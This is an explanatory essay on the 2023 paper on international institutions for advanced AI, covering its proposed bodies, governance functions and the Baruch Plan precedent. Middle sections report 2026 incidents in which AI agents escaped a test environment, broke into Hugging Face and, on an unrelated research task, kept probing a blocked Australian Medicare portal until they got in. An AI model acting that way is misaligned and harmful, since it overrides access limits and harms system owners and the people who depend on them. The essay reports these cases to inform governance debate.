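# International institutions for advanced AI: the 2023 proposals from GovAI and Google DeepMind researchers

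## Who wrote the 2023 paper, and what it was answering

In July 2023 eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, several universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper about how countries might govern artificial intelligence together. They listed eight tasks that might need doing internationally, from setting safety standards to sharing access to the best systems, and sketched four kinds of organisation that could do them. By "advanced AI" they meant systems that are highly capable and general purpose, such as a language model that writes code and answers chemistry questions, rather than a program that only plays chess. They argued for acting internationally because a system from one country can help or harm people in many others.

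A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law on those that join it. An intergovernmental organisation is a body whose member states usually create it by treaty, pay for it and vote in it. Examples are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for international flights, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has promoted peaceful nuclear energy and checked that states do not divert it to weapons. A standard is an agreed written description of how to make, test or manage something. Standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a law or contract requires them or when customers refuse anything else. A public-private partnership pools money and staff from governments and companies, and often from charities. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, for example, funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts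 with drug companies for vaccination programmes in low-income countries.

By mid-2023, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already had its AI Principles, and the standards bodies ISO and IEC had begun work on AI standards. Ho and colleagues found little to help countries apply such standards or to check whether anyone followed them.

### The calls of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by April 2023 people were proposing a world body for AI almost weekly. In mid-April the *Financial Times* ran an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth. *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023) highlighted the essay's suggestion that an intergovernmental organisation take over some AI research, which would remove the profit motive. A few days after Hogarth's essay, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI would eventually need international treaties.

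In the same week, *The Economist* published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who used to teach at New York University, and Anka Reuel, a computer science researcher at Stanford. They worried about cybercrime, a flood of misinformation before the 2024 American election, and tools that could help someone design a new toxin. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they counted 37 new regulations around the world that had mentioned AI in the past year, with little co-ordination among them. They wanted a neutral non-profit agency backed by governments, large technology companies and universities. Their precedents were the IAEA, which can inspect, and ICAO, which advises states. They did not choose between these two models, though governments would find it far easier to accept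 an agency that gives advice than one that can inspect data centres.

Some critics wanted no agency of either kind. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, a libertarian reply to the *Economist* article, objects that a powerful enough government could monitor how people use AI and punish anyone who uses it for unapproved purposes.

Marcus (2023) recalls in *Controlling AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him just before a US Senate hearing in May that he supported an international agency, and then surprised him by telling the senators too.

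On 22 May 2023 Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set out their own version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond even human-level AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold, perhaps of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a company deploys a model. In their view, tracking computing power and energy use gave some hope of putting such a scheme into practice. Companies could begin by adopting parts of it voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. They thought models below the threshold should need no licence or audit, and that each country should decide for itself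 what an AI may say. They also briefly suggested a joint project of major governments that many existing efforts would join.

The Elders, a group of former presidents, prime ministers and senior UN officials chaired by Mary Robinson, also made their call in May, and it was the most specific about procedure. They wanted one or more countries to ask, through the UN General Assembly, for the International Law Commission (the UN's panel of legal experts) to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. They took the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as models. They also wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits.

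By Marcus's account, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called in June for something like an IAEA and also for "a CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together. On 12 June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would react favourably to a new UN agency on AI and suggested the IAEA as a model, since it is knowledge-based and has some regulatory powers (Lederer 2023, *UN chief wants to tackle the 'monster' of digital disinformation*).

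Nearly all of these people named the IAEA as a precedent, but they wanted quite different things from it, so governments could learn very little from the comparison about what they would be signing. Altman and his co-authors wanted an agency concerned only with existential risk, which would inspect a small number of very large projects. Marcus and Reuel's agency would deal with misinformation, privacy and fairness, which are problems of ordinary systems that millions of people already use. The Elders wanted a treaty, and Guterres wanted a UN agency with expertise and a few powers.

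In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, the DeepMind announcement of 11 July, Ho (2023) grants that comparisons with ICAO, CERN and the IAEA are a useful start, but points out that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. The July paper therefore starts with the benefits and risks that need managing internationally, works out the tasks that follow, and only then looks for organisations that could perform them.

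### The eleven authors

Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, and Miles Brundage at OpenAI. Robert Trager was at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and at GovAI. The others gave university affiliations: Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, at Montreal; Allison Carnegie at Columbia; Rumman Chowdhury at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center; Gillian Hadfield at Toronto; Margaret Levi at Stanford; and Duncan Snidal at Nuffield College, Oxford. Hadfield also did contract work for OpenAI. Carnegie, Snidal and Trager are political scientists who study relations between states. Their background helps explain why the paper discusses the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, more than it discusses neural networks.

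GovAI is a research non-profit that mainly studies the threats general-purpose AI may pose to security. Dafoe founded it in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 he took a senior job at DeepMind, which Oxford would not let him combine with his university post, and GovAI left the university to become independent. Ben Garfinkel now leads it. Only Trager lists GovAI as an affiliation on the paper, so calling the paper joint work by GovAI and DeepMind researchers depends on his affiliation and Dafoe's history with GovAI.

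The project began before the public calls. The authors thank participants in two "IGOTAI" seminars for discussing early work. The first was in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out, and the second was in June 2023. Some of the authors had also taken part in the debate themselves. Chowdhury had called for global oversight of AI in a *Wired* article, which the paper cites among the recent calls. Brundage appears in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's post on superintelligence. Dafoe had co-written a study of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Five of the eleven authors (Ho, Barnhart, Trager, Brundage and Hadfield) co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with many others. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* describes it as one of the earliest thorough treatments of the case for regulating the most capable systems.

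Four of the authors were employed by companies that the proposed institutions would govern, and Hadfield was a contractor for one of them. These ties matter most where the companies would also be suppliers. A partnership to spread access might buy its technology from them, and a joint safety laboratory would need their models. Marcus had warned in June of "regulatory capture", in which governments write rules that protect the leading firms and do too little for everyone else. To prevent this, he wanted independent scientists, ethicists and civil society to be involved. The paper's authors include independent academics, but none lists a civil society group as an affiliation.

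### The four models and their limits

Ho and colleagues give their organisations these names:

- The Commission on Frontier AI would be an intergovernmental body of experts that assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks.
- The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. (The paper's summary table has "Agency" in place of "Organization"; it is the same body.)
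- The Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international public-private partnership that acquires or develops advanced AI and widens access to it.
- The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together, with plenty of computing power, to work on making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse.

They call these "idealized models". Each describes a role that a new or existing organisation could fill, and companies, universities and non-governmental groups might take part as well as governments. The authors say that their list of tasks is not exhaustive. They do not argue that their grouping of the tasks is the most promising, and they suggest a few mergers. For example, the Commission and the Safety Project could become one body, since the people who summarise research and the people who do it have much to offer each other. The paper contains no draft treaty or budget.

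Ho and colleagues also raise many doubts about their own proposals. A Commission might fail to reach consensus because so little research exists and politics gets in the way. Standards might lag behind the technology, and states might not adopt them. They wonder whether other kinds of development aid would do more for poor countries than the Collaborative, and they worry that the Safety Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most powerful systems. They still claim that the options deserve study before anyone needs them.

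### The popular shorthand

Most public discussion uses existing bodies as shorthand: an IPCC for AI, an ICAO, an IAEA and a CERN. The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assesses climate research for governments. The four names roughly stand for a scientific commission, a standards body, an inspectorate and a joint project. The paper's list also has four entries, but the two lists do not match one to one.

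| Shorthand | What the existing body does | Where Ho and colleagues place it |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assesses climate research | Commission on Frontier AI, with similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer |
| ICAO | Sets rules for international aviation | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites; also keeps a reserve of reactor fuel | Advanced AI Governance Organization for the monitoring; Frontier AI Collaborative for the fuel reserve |
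| CERN | Runs a shared physics laboratory | AI Safety Project, with the fusion experiment ITER |
| No common name | Gavi and the Global Fund pay for vaccines and medicines in poorer countries | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The IPCC is the easiest to match to the paper, since the Commission would do for AI roughly what the panel does for climate. The IAEA is harder, because the popular list assigns standards and inspection to separate bodies, while the paper gives both to its Governance Organization and treats monitoring only as a possibility. The authors describe a range of monitoring, from states reporting on themselves to inspections of large data centres, which they say "some observers" have asked about. In the footnotes, they place much of the public debate under the Governance Organization, citing OpenAI's post, the *Economist* article, The Elders' statement and Guterres's June remarks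 as proposals for a body of this type.

The IAEA also appears under the Collaborative because of its fuel bank, a stock of low-enriched uranium that a country can buy from if its normal supply fails, so that it has less reason to enrich uranium itself. "An IAEA for AI" could therefore mean an inspector or a supplier, though almost everyone who used the phrase in 2023 meant an inspector.

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered in July 2023, days after the paper appeared, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a single new UN entity and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible inspirations for it. He did not specify there which of them the new entity would resemble, though they do very different work. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants, for example, while the IPCC has no power over anyone.

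"A CERN for AI" is the most misleading label because it suggests a laboratory where countries build powerful AI together, which some of its advocates do want. The AI Safety Project is modelled on CERN but has a much narrower purpose. It would study how to make systems safe, using models obtained by agreement with the companies that build them. Unlike CERN, it would not have to be intergovernmental. In the paper, a different institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative, might build frontier systems jointly if buying them from companies were not enough. Ho (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute under the same title as the paper, mentions that the chair of the British government's new AI taskforce had proposed a project like CERN. The chair was Hogarth, whose *Financial Times* essay the paper cites in its section on the Collaborative,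 not in the one on the Safety Project.

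## Why govern AI internationally, and the eight tasks the paper lists

Ho and colleagues argue only that managing AI "could require" governance above the level of the state. They give four main reasons: misuse and accidents cross borders, a country's own rules cannot protect it from systems built elsewhere, competition tempts governments to regulate too little, and the benefits of AI will not reach poorer countries on their own. Each reason is open to a serious objection. There is also more evidence to judge them by than in 2023, because AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times in 2026.

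### Harm that crosses borders

The paper's examples of misuse come mostly from chemistry, biology and computer crime. By 2023 some AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals, and others could write code and search it for weaknesses. Someone in one country can use such a system to harm people in any other. Ho and colleagues also worry about accidents. It is hard to build a system that behaves as intended in new situations, and as systems improve, companies have more reason to use them where a failure would do serious damage.

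An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, often using the internet, with little human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, Calcalist reported. In May, Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life. Anthropic's agents have also carried out hacks, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things users did not intend, Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

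The case with the fullest public record happened in Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the unreleased model internally. The company had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. Nobody had told the agent to attack anything. The portal held no personal medical records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor.

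One objection is that countries should defend themselves, since a secure website keeps out agents from everywhere. The Australian government gives its own agencies similar advice in the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, warning that frontier AI makes known weaknesses and old systems more dangerous. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. Ho and colleagues accept the logic, and think an international rule-making body may be valuable if countries' own technical defences are not sufficient.

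The defences were not sufficient in this case. Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent several times before it got through, and the government's systems never detected the intrusion. But better security might well have stopped it, so the breach is only moderate evidence for the paper's claim. The claim is stronger for biology, because an agency can patch a website in days, while a country needs months or years to develop a vaccine and vaccinate everyone. Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, and Ho and colleagues want rules for AI developers in addition to such measures.

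### What one country can do alone

Ho and colleagues say that national regulation may be ineffective against AI risks even within the country that adopts it, because people there can use foreign AI products and be affected by accidents in other countries. They do not discuss the obvious counter-example that large markets often regulate beyond their borders. A foreign company that wants to sell in the European Union has to follow EU law and may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere.

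Australia is now trying this with a much smaller market. In November 2026 its government announced a new AI safety regulator (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The regulator could penalise companies that break safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Ministers are also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model.

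The Australian government has leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic are waiting for approval of large Australian data centres where they would be the main customers. A parliamentary committee proposed using this leverage, recommending that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

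This leverage has limits. Product rules do not cover a model that a company is still testing in its home country, as OpenAI was. Australia is therefore considering duties that cover every stage of development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, but it would have to enforce them on work done in another country. It has no leverage over a developer that wants nothing from Australia, such as a foreign military laboratory or a criminal group with a downloaded model. Larger states may also object. The US government had already criticised Australia for banning social media for children under 16, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

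The Medicare breach does not show whether national rules work, because Australia had hardly any that applied. The agent broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Still, the paper's claim looks too strong. A country with a large or attractive market can probably make the big commercial developers follow its rules. Most countries lack such a market and would have to rely on rules that others write.

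### Competition, benefits and the speed of global bodies

Governments may hesitate to regulate AI strictly if they think a rival will pull ahead. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that people were already using national competitiveness as an argument against regulation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the point about the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning and warn of a race to the bottom on safety. They see three dangers in racing: a rival may win, the race may set off a war, or people may lose control of the systems.

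If the problem is mainly a contest between two countries, a deal between them might be enough, and two governments can agree much faster than 190. Ho and colleagues partly accept this. They say small groups of leading states may have to deal with urgent risks first, and that safety could be a shared interest of the major powers, but they expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

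The paper's best reason for including more countries is that training AI models is getting cheaper. It cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more countries and companies could build it. A deal between two states would help for a while, but they would eventually have to bring in others.

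How much international agreement the world needs also depends partly on what governments believe about the risks. A government that seriously expects to lose control of its own systems has reason to regulate them whatever its rival does. Governments need a treaty mainly when they think the danger is small, or that most of the harm will fall on other people. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety on its own as well as by agreement.

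The last premise is about benefits. Many countries lack the internet access, computing power or trained people to make much use of AI, and companies may not design systems for their languages and needs. Developers may also refuse to export to countries with unsuitable rules. However, AI has spread very quickly without any international programme. Ho and colleagues say that billions of people use it every day and that models that were at the frontier a year ago are widely available. They could answer that a chatbot on a phone does little for a clinic without reliable electricity, but that makes AI look like one part of a larger development problem, which governments and aid agencies already have institutions to address.

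Some people accept all four premises but doubt that global bodies can act in time. Australia's response illustrates how long even one motivated government takes. OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September 2026, ministers accepted the recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. A treaty among many states would almost certainly take longer. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international body could work with faster expert groups, or that like-minded countries could begin as a club. They acknowledge that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

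### Eight functions and four objectives

From these premises the authors derive their eight tasks, which they call governance functions, and sort them into two groups. The first group is about research, development and the spread of technology:

- Conduct or support AI safety research: study what makes systems dangerous or unreliable, and find safer ways to train and release them.
- Build consensus on opportunities and risks: help countries reach a common understanding of what AI can do and how to manage it.
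- Develop frontier AI: build the most capable systems.
- Distribute and enable access: get advanced systems to people who lack them, and provide the education, infrastructure and support for local businesses that they need to use them.

The other group is about making and enforcing international rules:

- Set safety norms and standards: write guidelines for how companies should develop and deploy AI and how states should regulate it.
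- Support implementation: help countries put the standards into practice.
- Monitor compliance: audit or evaluate, and issue certificates or licences.
- Control AI inputs: manage or monitor the ingredients of dangerous systems, such as models, data and compute (computing power).

The functions serve four objectives. Spreading beneficial technology and ensuring safe development and use need little explanation. Harmonising regulation means making national rules similar enough that they do not get in the way of trade and innovation. Managing geopolitical risk factors means dealing with the rivalry that tempts states to cut corners. Ho and colleagues set the functions against the objectives in a table and judge whether each function would help. Turned on its side, it reads:

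| Function | Spreading technology | Harmonising regulation | Safe development and use | Geopolitical risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Building consensus | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Developing frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distributing access | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Setting standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supporting implementation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
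| Monitoring compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Controlling inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

Harmonising regulation needs only standards and help in applying them. Safe development and use is the only objective that every function might serve, though only consensus, standards and implementation support are marked "yes". International safety research is marked "maybe" because it is useful only if it speeds up the work or spreads the results more widely than companies would by themselves. Monitoring and control of inputs are marked "yes" only for managing geopolitical risk, presumably because rivals who distrust each other will want proof of compliance. Joint development and shared access are marked "maybe" for that objective, since access to good systems could reward states that accept the rules.

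Some of the "no" entries are doubtful. The table lists consensus as doing nothing for geopolitical risk, but the paper later says that broad agreement about the risks may help persuade states to accept monitoring. The table also has "no" for whether standards help spread the technology, although the paper argues that developers may withhold AI from countries with unsuitable regulation. The table probably shows only direct effects.

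In 2023, existing international efforts covered only three of the eight functions: consensus, standards and control of inputs. For control of inputs, "International Institutions for Advanced AI" cites the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use to stop the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. This is an odd example of international governance, because three countries are acting together against a fourth.

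Ho and colleagues do not explain in detail how control of inputs would work. Their table assigns the task to the Advanced AI Governance Organization, but the section on that organisation discusses standards, implementation and monitoring, and mentions computing resources mainly as something to offer states that join. They say that controls could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and make monitoring easier, but that the trade-offs are significant because the same chips and data have harmless uses. They do not say who would decide which inputs to control, or whether China would have a vote.

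### The Medicare breach and the eight functions

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records or credentials, though Dinheiro Vivo reported that the agent did view credentials.

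OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, roughly 54 days after it happened. It first told someone in Australia at least 29 days later, on 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there began to look at the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

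An international standard could have removed most of the 29 days, though it would not have shortened the first 54. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply" when it learned of the breaches. In early September, after Reuters reported on another episode involving its agents, OpenAI had said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. American law did not generally require a report either. A rule with a deadline of a few days and a named official to contact would have been enough. Australia can write that rule for itself, but OpenAI had more than 100 organisations to notify, and a common standard would also help those in countries without such a law.

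Monitoring might have done so, depending on its form. The parliamentary committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. These experts could have passed on the news in August, but to catch the breach in June they would have needed an alarm that went off while the agent was running. Searching the records afterwards is slow and expensive. OpenAI said its review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. Inspectors who only tracked the chips in its data centres would have seen nothing wrong.

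After the breach, OpenAI added real-time alarms. It then alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is one case, based on the company's own account, but it suggests that outside monitors could do a lot by checking that developers have such alarms.

Safety research is the function most likely to have prevented the breach itself. The agent had an ordinary research task but kept looking for a way in after the portal refused it, which OpenAI did not intend. A large international programme might have found a way to train agents to stop when they are refused access. Underfunding was probably part of the problem, since Kwon said that OpenAI had "substantially increased" the share of its computing power used to make models behave as intended, to a "low double-digit percentage".

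International help with implementation would have mattered less in Australia, which already had advice from its own auditors, than in a poorer country without such auditors. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office found Services Australia's arrangements for cybersecurity incidents only "partly effective", and the agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

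Wider access to advanced AI might have helped. In October 2026 security researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a popular programming language, and the Australian government took several websites down to fix them. If Services Australia had used similar tools on the Medicare portal before June, it might have found the weakness first. Joint development of frontier AI would not have helped, because an international laboratory would also have to test its agents and could make the same mistake. Consensus would have done little directly, but an authoritative warning about agents might have led Australia to write its reporting rules before the breach.

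The paper's example of controlling inputs, export controls on sales to China, would have made no difference because those controls do not restrict an American company. But the paper's definition of inputs includes models as well as chips, so it could cover a rule requiring permission before giving internet access to a model that lacks the usual safeguards. Such a rule might have stopped the agent from reaching the portal.

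## Arguing from existing international organisations

Most people who propose an international body for AI point to one that already exists. The comparison can show that states have handed over a similar task before, which counters the claim that they never would. It can supply ideas about design, such as how members should vote or what inspectors may see. They can also use it to predict that whatever worked for aviation or nuclear material will work for AI.

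Predicting that an AI institution will succeed because an earlier organisation did requires by far the most evidence. One example is enough to show that states can delegate a task, and even a failed organisation can provide a good design idea. A prediction requires evidence that AI resembles the earlier case in whatever made that organisation succeed, as well as a count of the organisations that failed.

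Ho and colleagues mainly use existing organisations as a source of design ideas. They suggest that the Commission on Frontier AI might copy the IPCC, where governments and scientists approve key documents line by line. They also cite CERN when they suggest that the AI Safety Project could license valuable inventions cheaply to its members. They draw warnings from past treaties too, noting that states found it hard to agree on verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to do so for the Biological Weapons Convention. When they write that their models "have precedents in existing organizations", they claim only that such institutions are possible. They make almost no forecasts, and their assessment of each model ends in doubt. Ho had already granted that AI is a different kind of technology, so the objection that software is not uranium does little to weaken the paper's argument.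 It is a much stronger objection to simple calls for "an IAEA for AI".

Ho and colleagues oddly include the Atomic Development Authority among their precedents for the Frontier AI Collaborative, listing it with "international organizations that hold and control powerful technologies". The Authority existed only in American proposals of 1946, so it is not evidence that states will give up control of a dangerous technology. If anything, it suggests that they will not. The proposals may still offer lessons about design, and Dafoe had already studied their history in detail.

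### The Baruch Plan of 1946

At the end of 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and had dropped two of them on Japan. Many of the scientists who had built them feared an arms race. In December Stalin agreed to a UN commission to study the control of atomic energy, and the General Assembly approved it the next month. The American government now needed a proposal for the commission. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how it arrived at one.

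The secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The committee asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to write a plan, which they finished in March 1946 as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The group thought that inspections alone could not control atomic energy. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all the world's raw materials for bombs and do all the dangerous work itself. It would run the mines, the refineries and its own reactors, and research weapons as well as peaceful uses. Countries could still have power stations, with fuel and licences from the Authority.

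The consultants also proposed that the Authority spread its plants over several countries, so that no country would have a dangerous lead if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in phases, but only once the Authority existed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on openness and co-operation more than on immediate punishment, so the scheme depended on the Americans and Soviets working together.

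The plan contained a technical mistake. Power stations would use "denatured" fuel, which people at the time believed could not be made into a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is impossible. A partnership that gave countries AI models with their dangerous abilities supposedly removed would depend on a similar belief, and its founders should test it before they sign.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he changed it a good deal. Private companies would do the mining and refining, and the Authority would run only the activities that threatened world security. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly an atomic attack. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose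 their power to veto decisions on atomic matters. The Soviet Union would also have to allow a survey of its resources as a first step, before the Americans gave anything comparable.

On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a different proposal. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. In effect, the two governments disagreed over whether the Soviets should open up before the Americans disarmed. Historians doubt that the Soviet government expected anyone to accept its plan. It probably wanted good publicity, and perhaps information about the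 American bomb programme.

Baruch chose to fight over the veto. Acheson and other critics thought this was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, without the Security Council's permission. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, was more worried about the survey. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, since the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The plan asked it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. By then Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital that he could hardly give way on it.

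Truman's government had lost hope by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. In the December vote on the plan, ten countries were in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which had the effect of a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had usually predicted that it would take twenty years. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The UN closed its commission in 1952. The IAEA, which began work five years later, was much weaker than the body Oppenheimer's group had wanted, according to Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026).

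### What Zaidi and Dafoe learned from it

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the episode for governing powerful new technologies. The most encouraging is that governments will sometimes consider ideas that would normally look naive. The Acheson-Lilienthal report became the basis of official American policy within three months. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, the war had made ordinary politics look inadequate, and the scientists campaigned hard.

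Much of the support was weak, however. Baruch gave up quickly once talks stalled. Some officials backed negotiations because the idea was popular, or because they expected to blame the Soviets when the talks failed. Byrnes set up his committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Zaidi and Dafoe think such people can still be useful to a campaign for international control, since they often hold the most power, but that campaigners should expect them to change sides. They also suggest that campaigners look for officials near retirement. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest case for an agreement with the Soviets just before he left office, when he had little to lose.

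Secrecy did a lot of damage. Groves won arguments by telling other officials that he knew things they did not. His forecast of a long American monopoly convinced Truman, and few people could challenge it. Companies that build advanced AI now have some of the same advantage, because they know what their unreleased models can do and governments largely do not.

The hardest problem was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both sides, and think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Ho and colleagues raise the same difficulty for AI. They suggest that automated monitoring, perhaps by AI systems, could check large training runs without revealing their contents.

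Zaidi and Dafoe also list the ways in which AI differs from the nuclear technology of the 1940s:

- Private companies do most AI development, while governments paid for and controlled early atomic research.
- AI is already valuable throughout the economy, and it is easier to enter the field.
- The dangers of a bomb are easier to understand than those of an AI accident, and probably easier to manage.
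- It is easier to check what other countries are doing with nuclear technology.
- Additional bombs add little once a country can strike back after any attack. AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops mattering.

All of these make an international agreement on AI harder, but some of the political differences favour one. The great powers knew less about each other in 1946 than they do now, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the powers' economic and political systems then gave them more directly opposed interests.

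They also warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case and that a large enough shock could have changed the result. They therefore advise readers to study how people formed beliefs and made decisions instead of drawing conclusions mainly from the outcome.

### Comparing problems instead of technologies

Duncan Snidal, one of the eleven authors of the 2023 paper, had helped to write a well-known theory of why international institutions differ so much. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue that states design them on purpose to solve particular problems. They look at five features:

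- Membership is the question of who may join. The G7 admits a few rich countries, while the UN is open to nearly all.
- Scope is the range of issues. States sometimes add an issue to win agreement, as when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb.
- Centralisation is how much a single body does for everyone. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, collects financial statistics on all its members.
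- Control is about who decides. Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but large economies have more votes in the IMF.
- Flexibility is how easily members can change the rules or suspend them in an emergency.

The right choices depend on the problem. Koremenos and colleagues ask how strongly states disagree about who should gain, how tempted they are to cheat, how many of them matter, and how uncertain they are about the facts or about each other. One of their conjectures is that states will restrict membership more when the temptation to cheat is stronger. Every unreliable member makes it harder for the others to keep their promises, and a club can reserve its benefits for countries that follow the rules. It can only do so if it can exclude outsiders from those benefits, which is nearly impossible with a benefit like ozone protection.

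Koremenos and colleagues' theory, which the 2023 paper does not cite, offers a better way to choose precedents than asking which technology AI most resembles. They give technical standards as an example of agreements that nobody has a reason to break. But a company that follows a costly AI safety rule while its rival ignores it may lose money or fall behind. An organisation that agrees on technical formats is therefore a poor guide to one that limits dangerous AI, even though people call both standards bodies.

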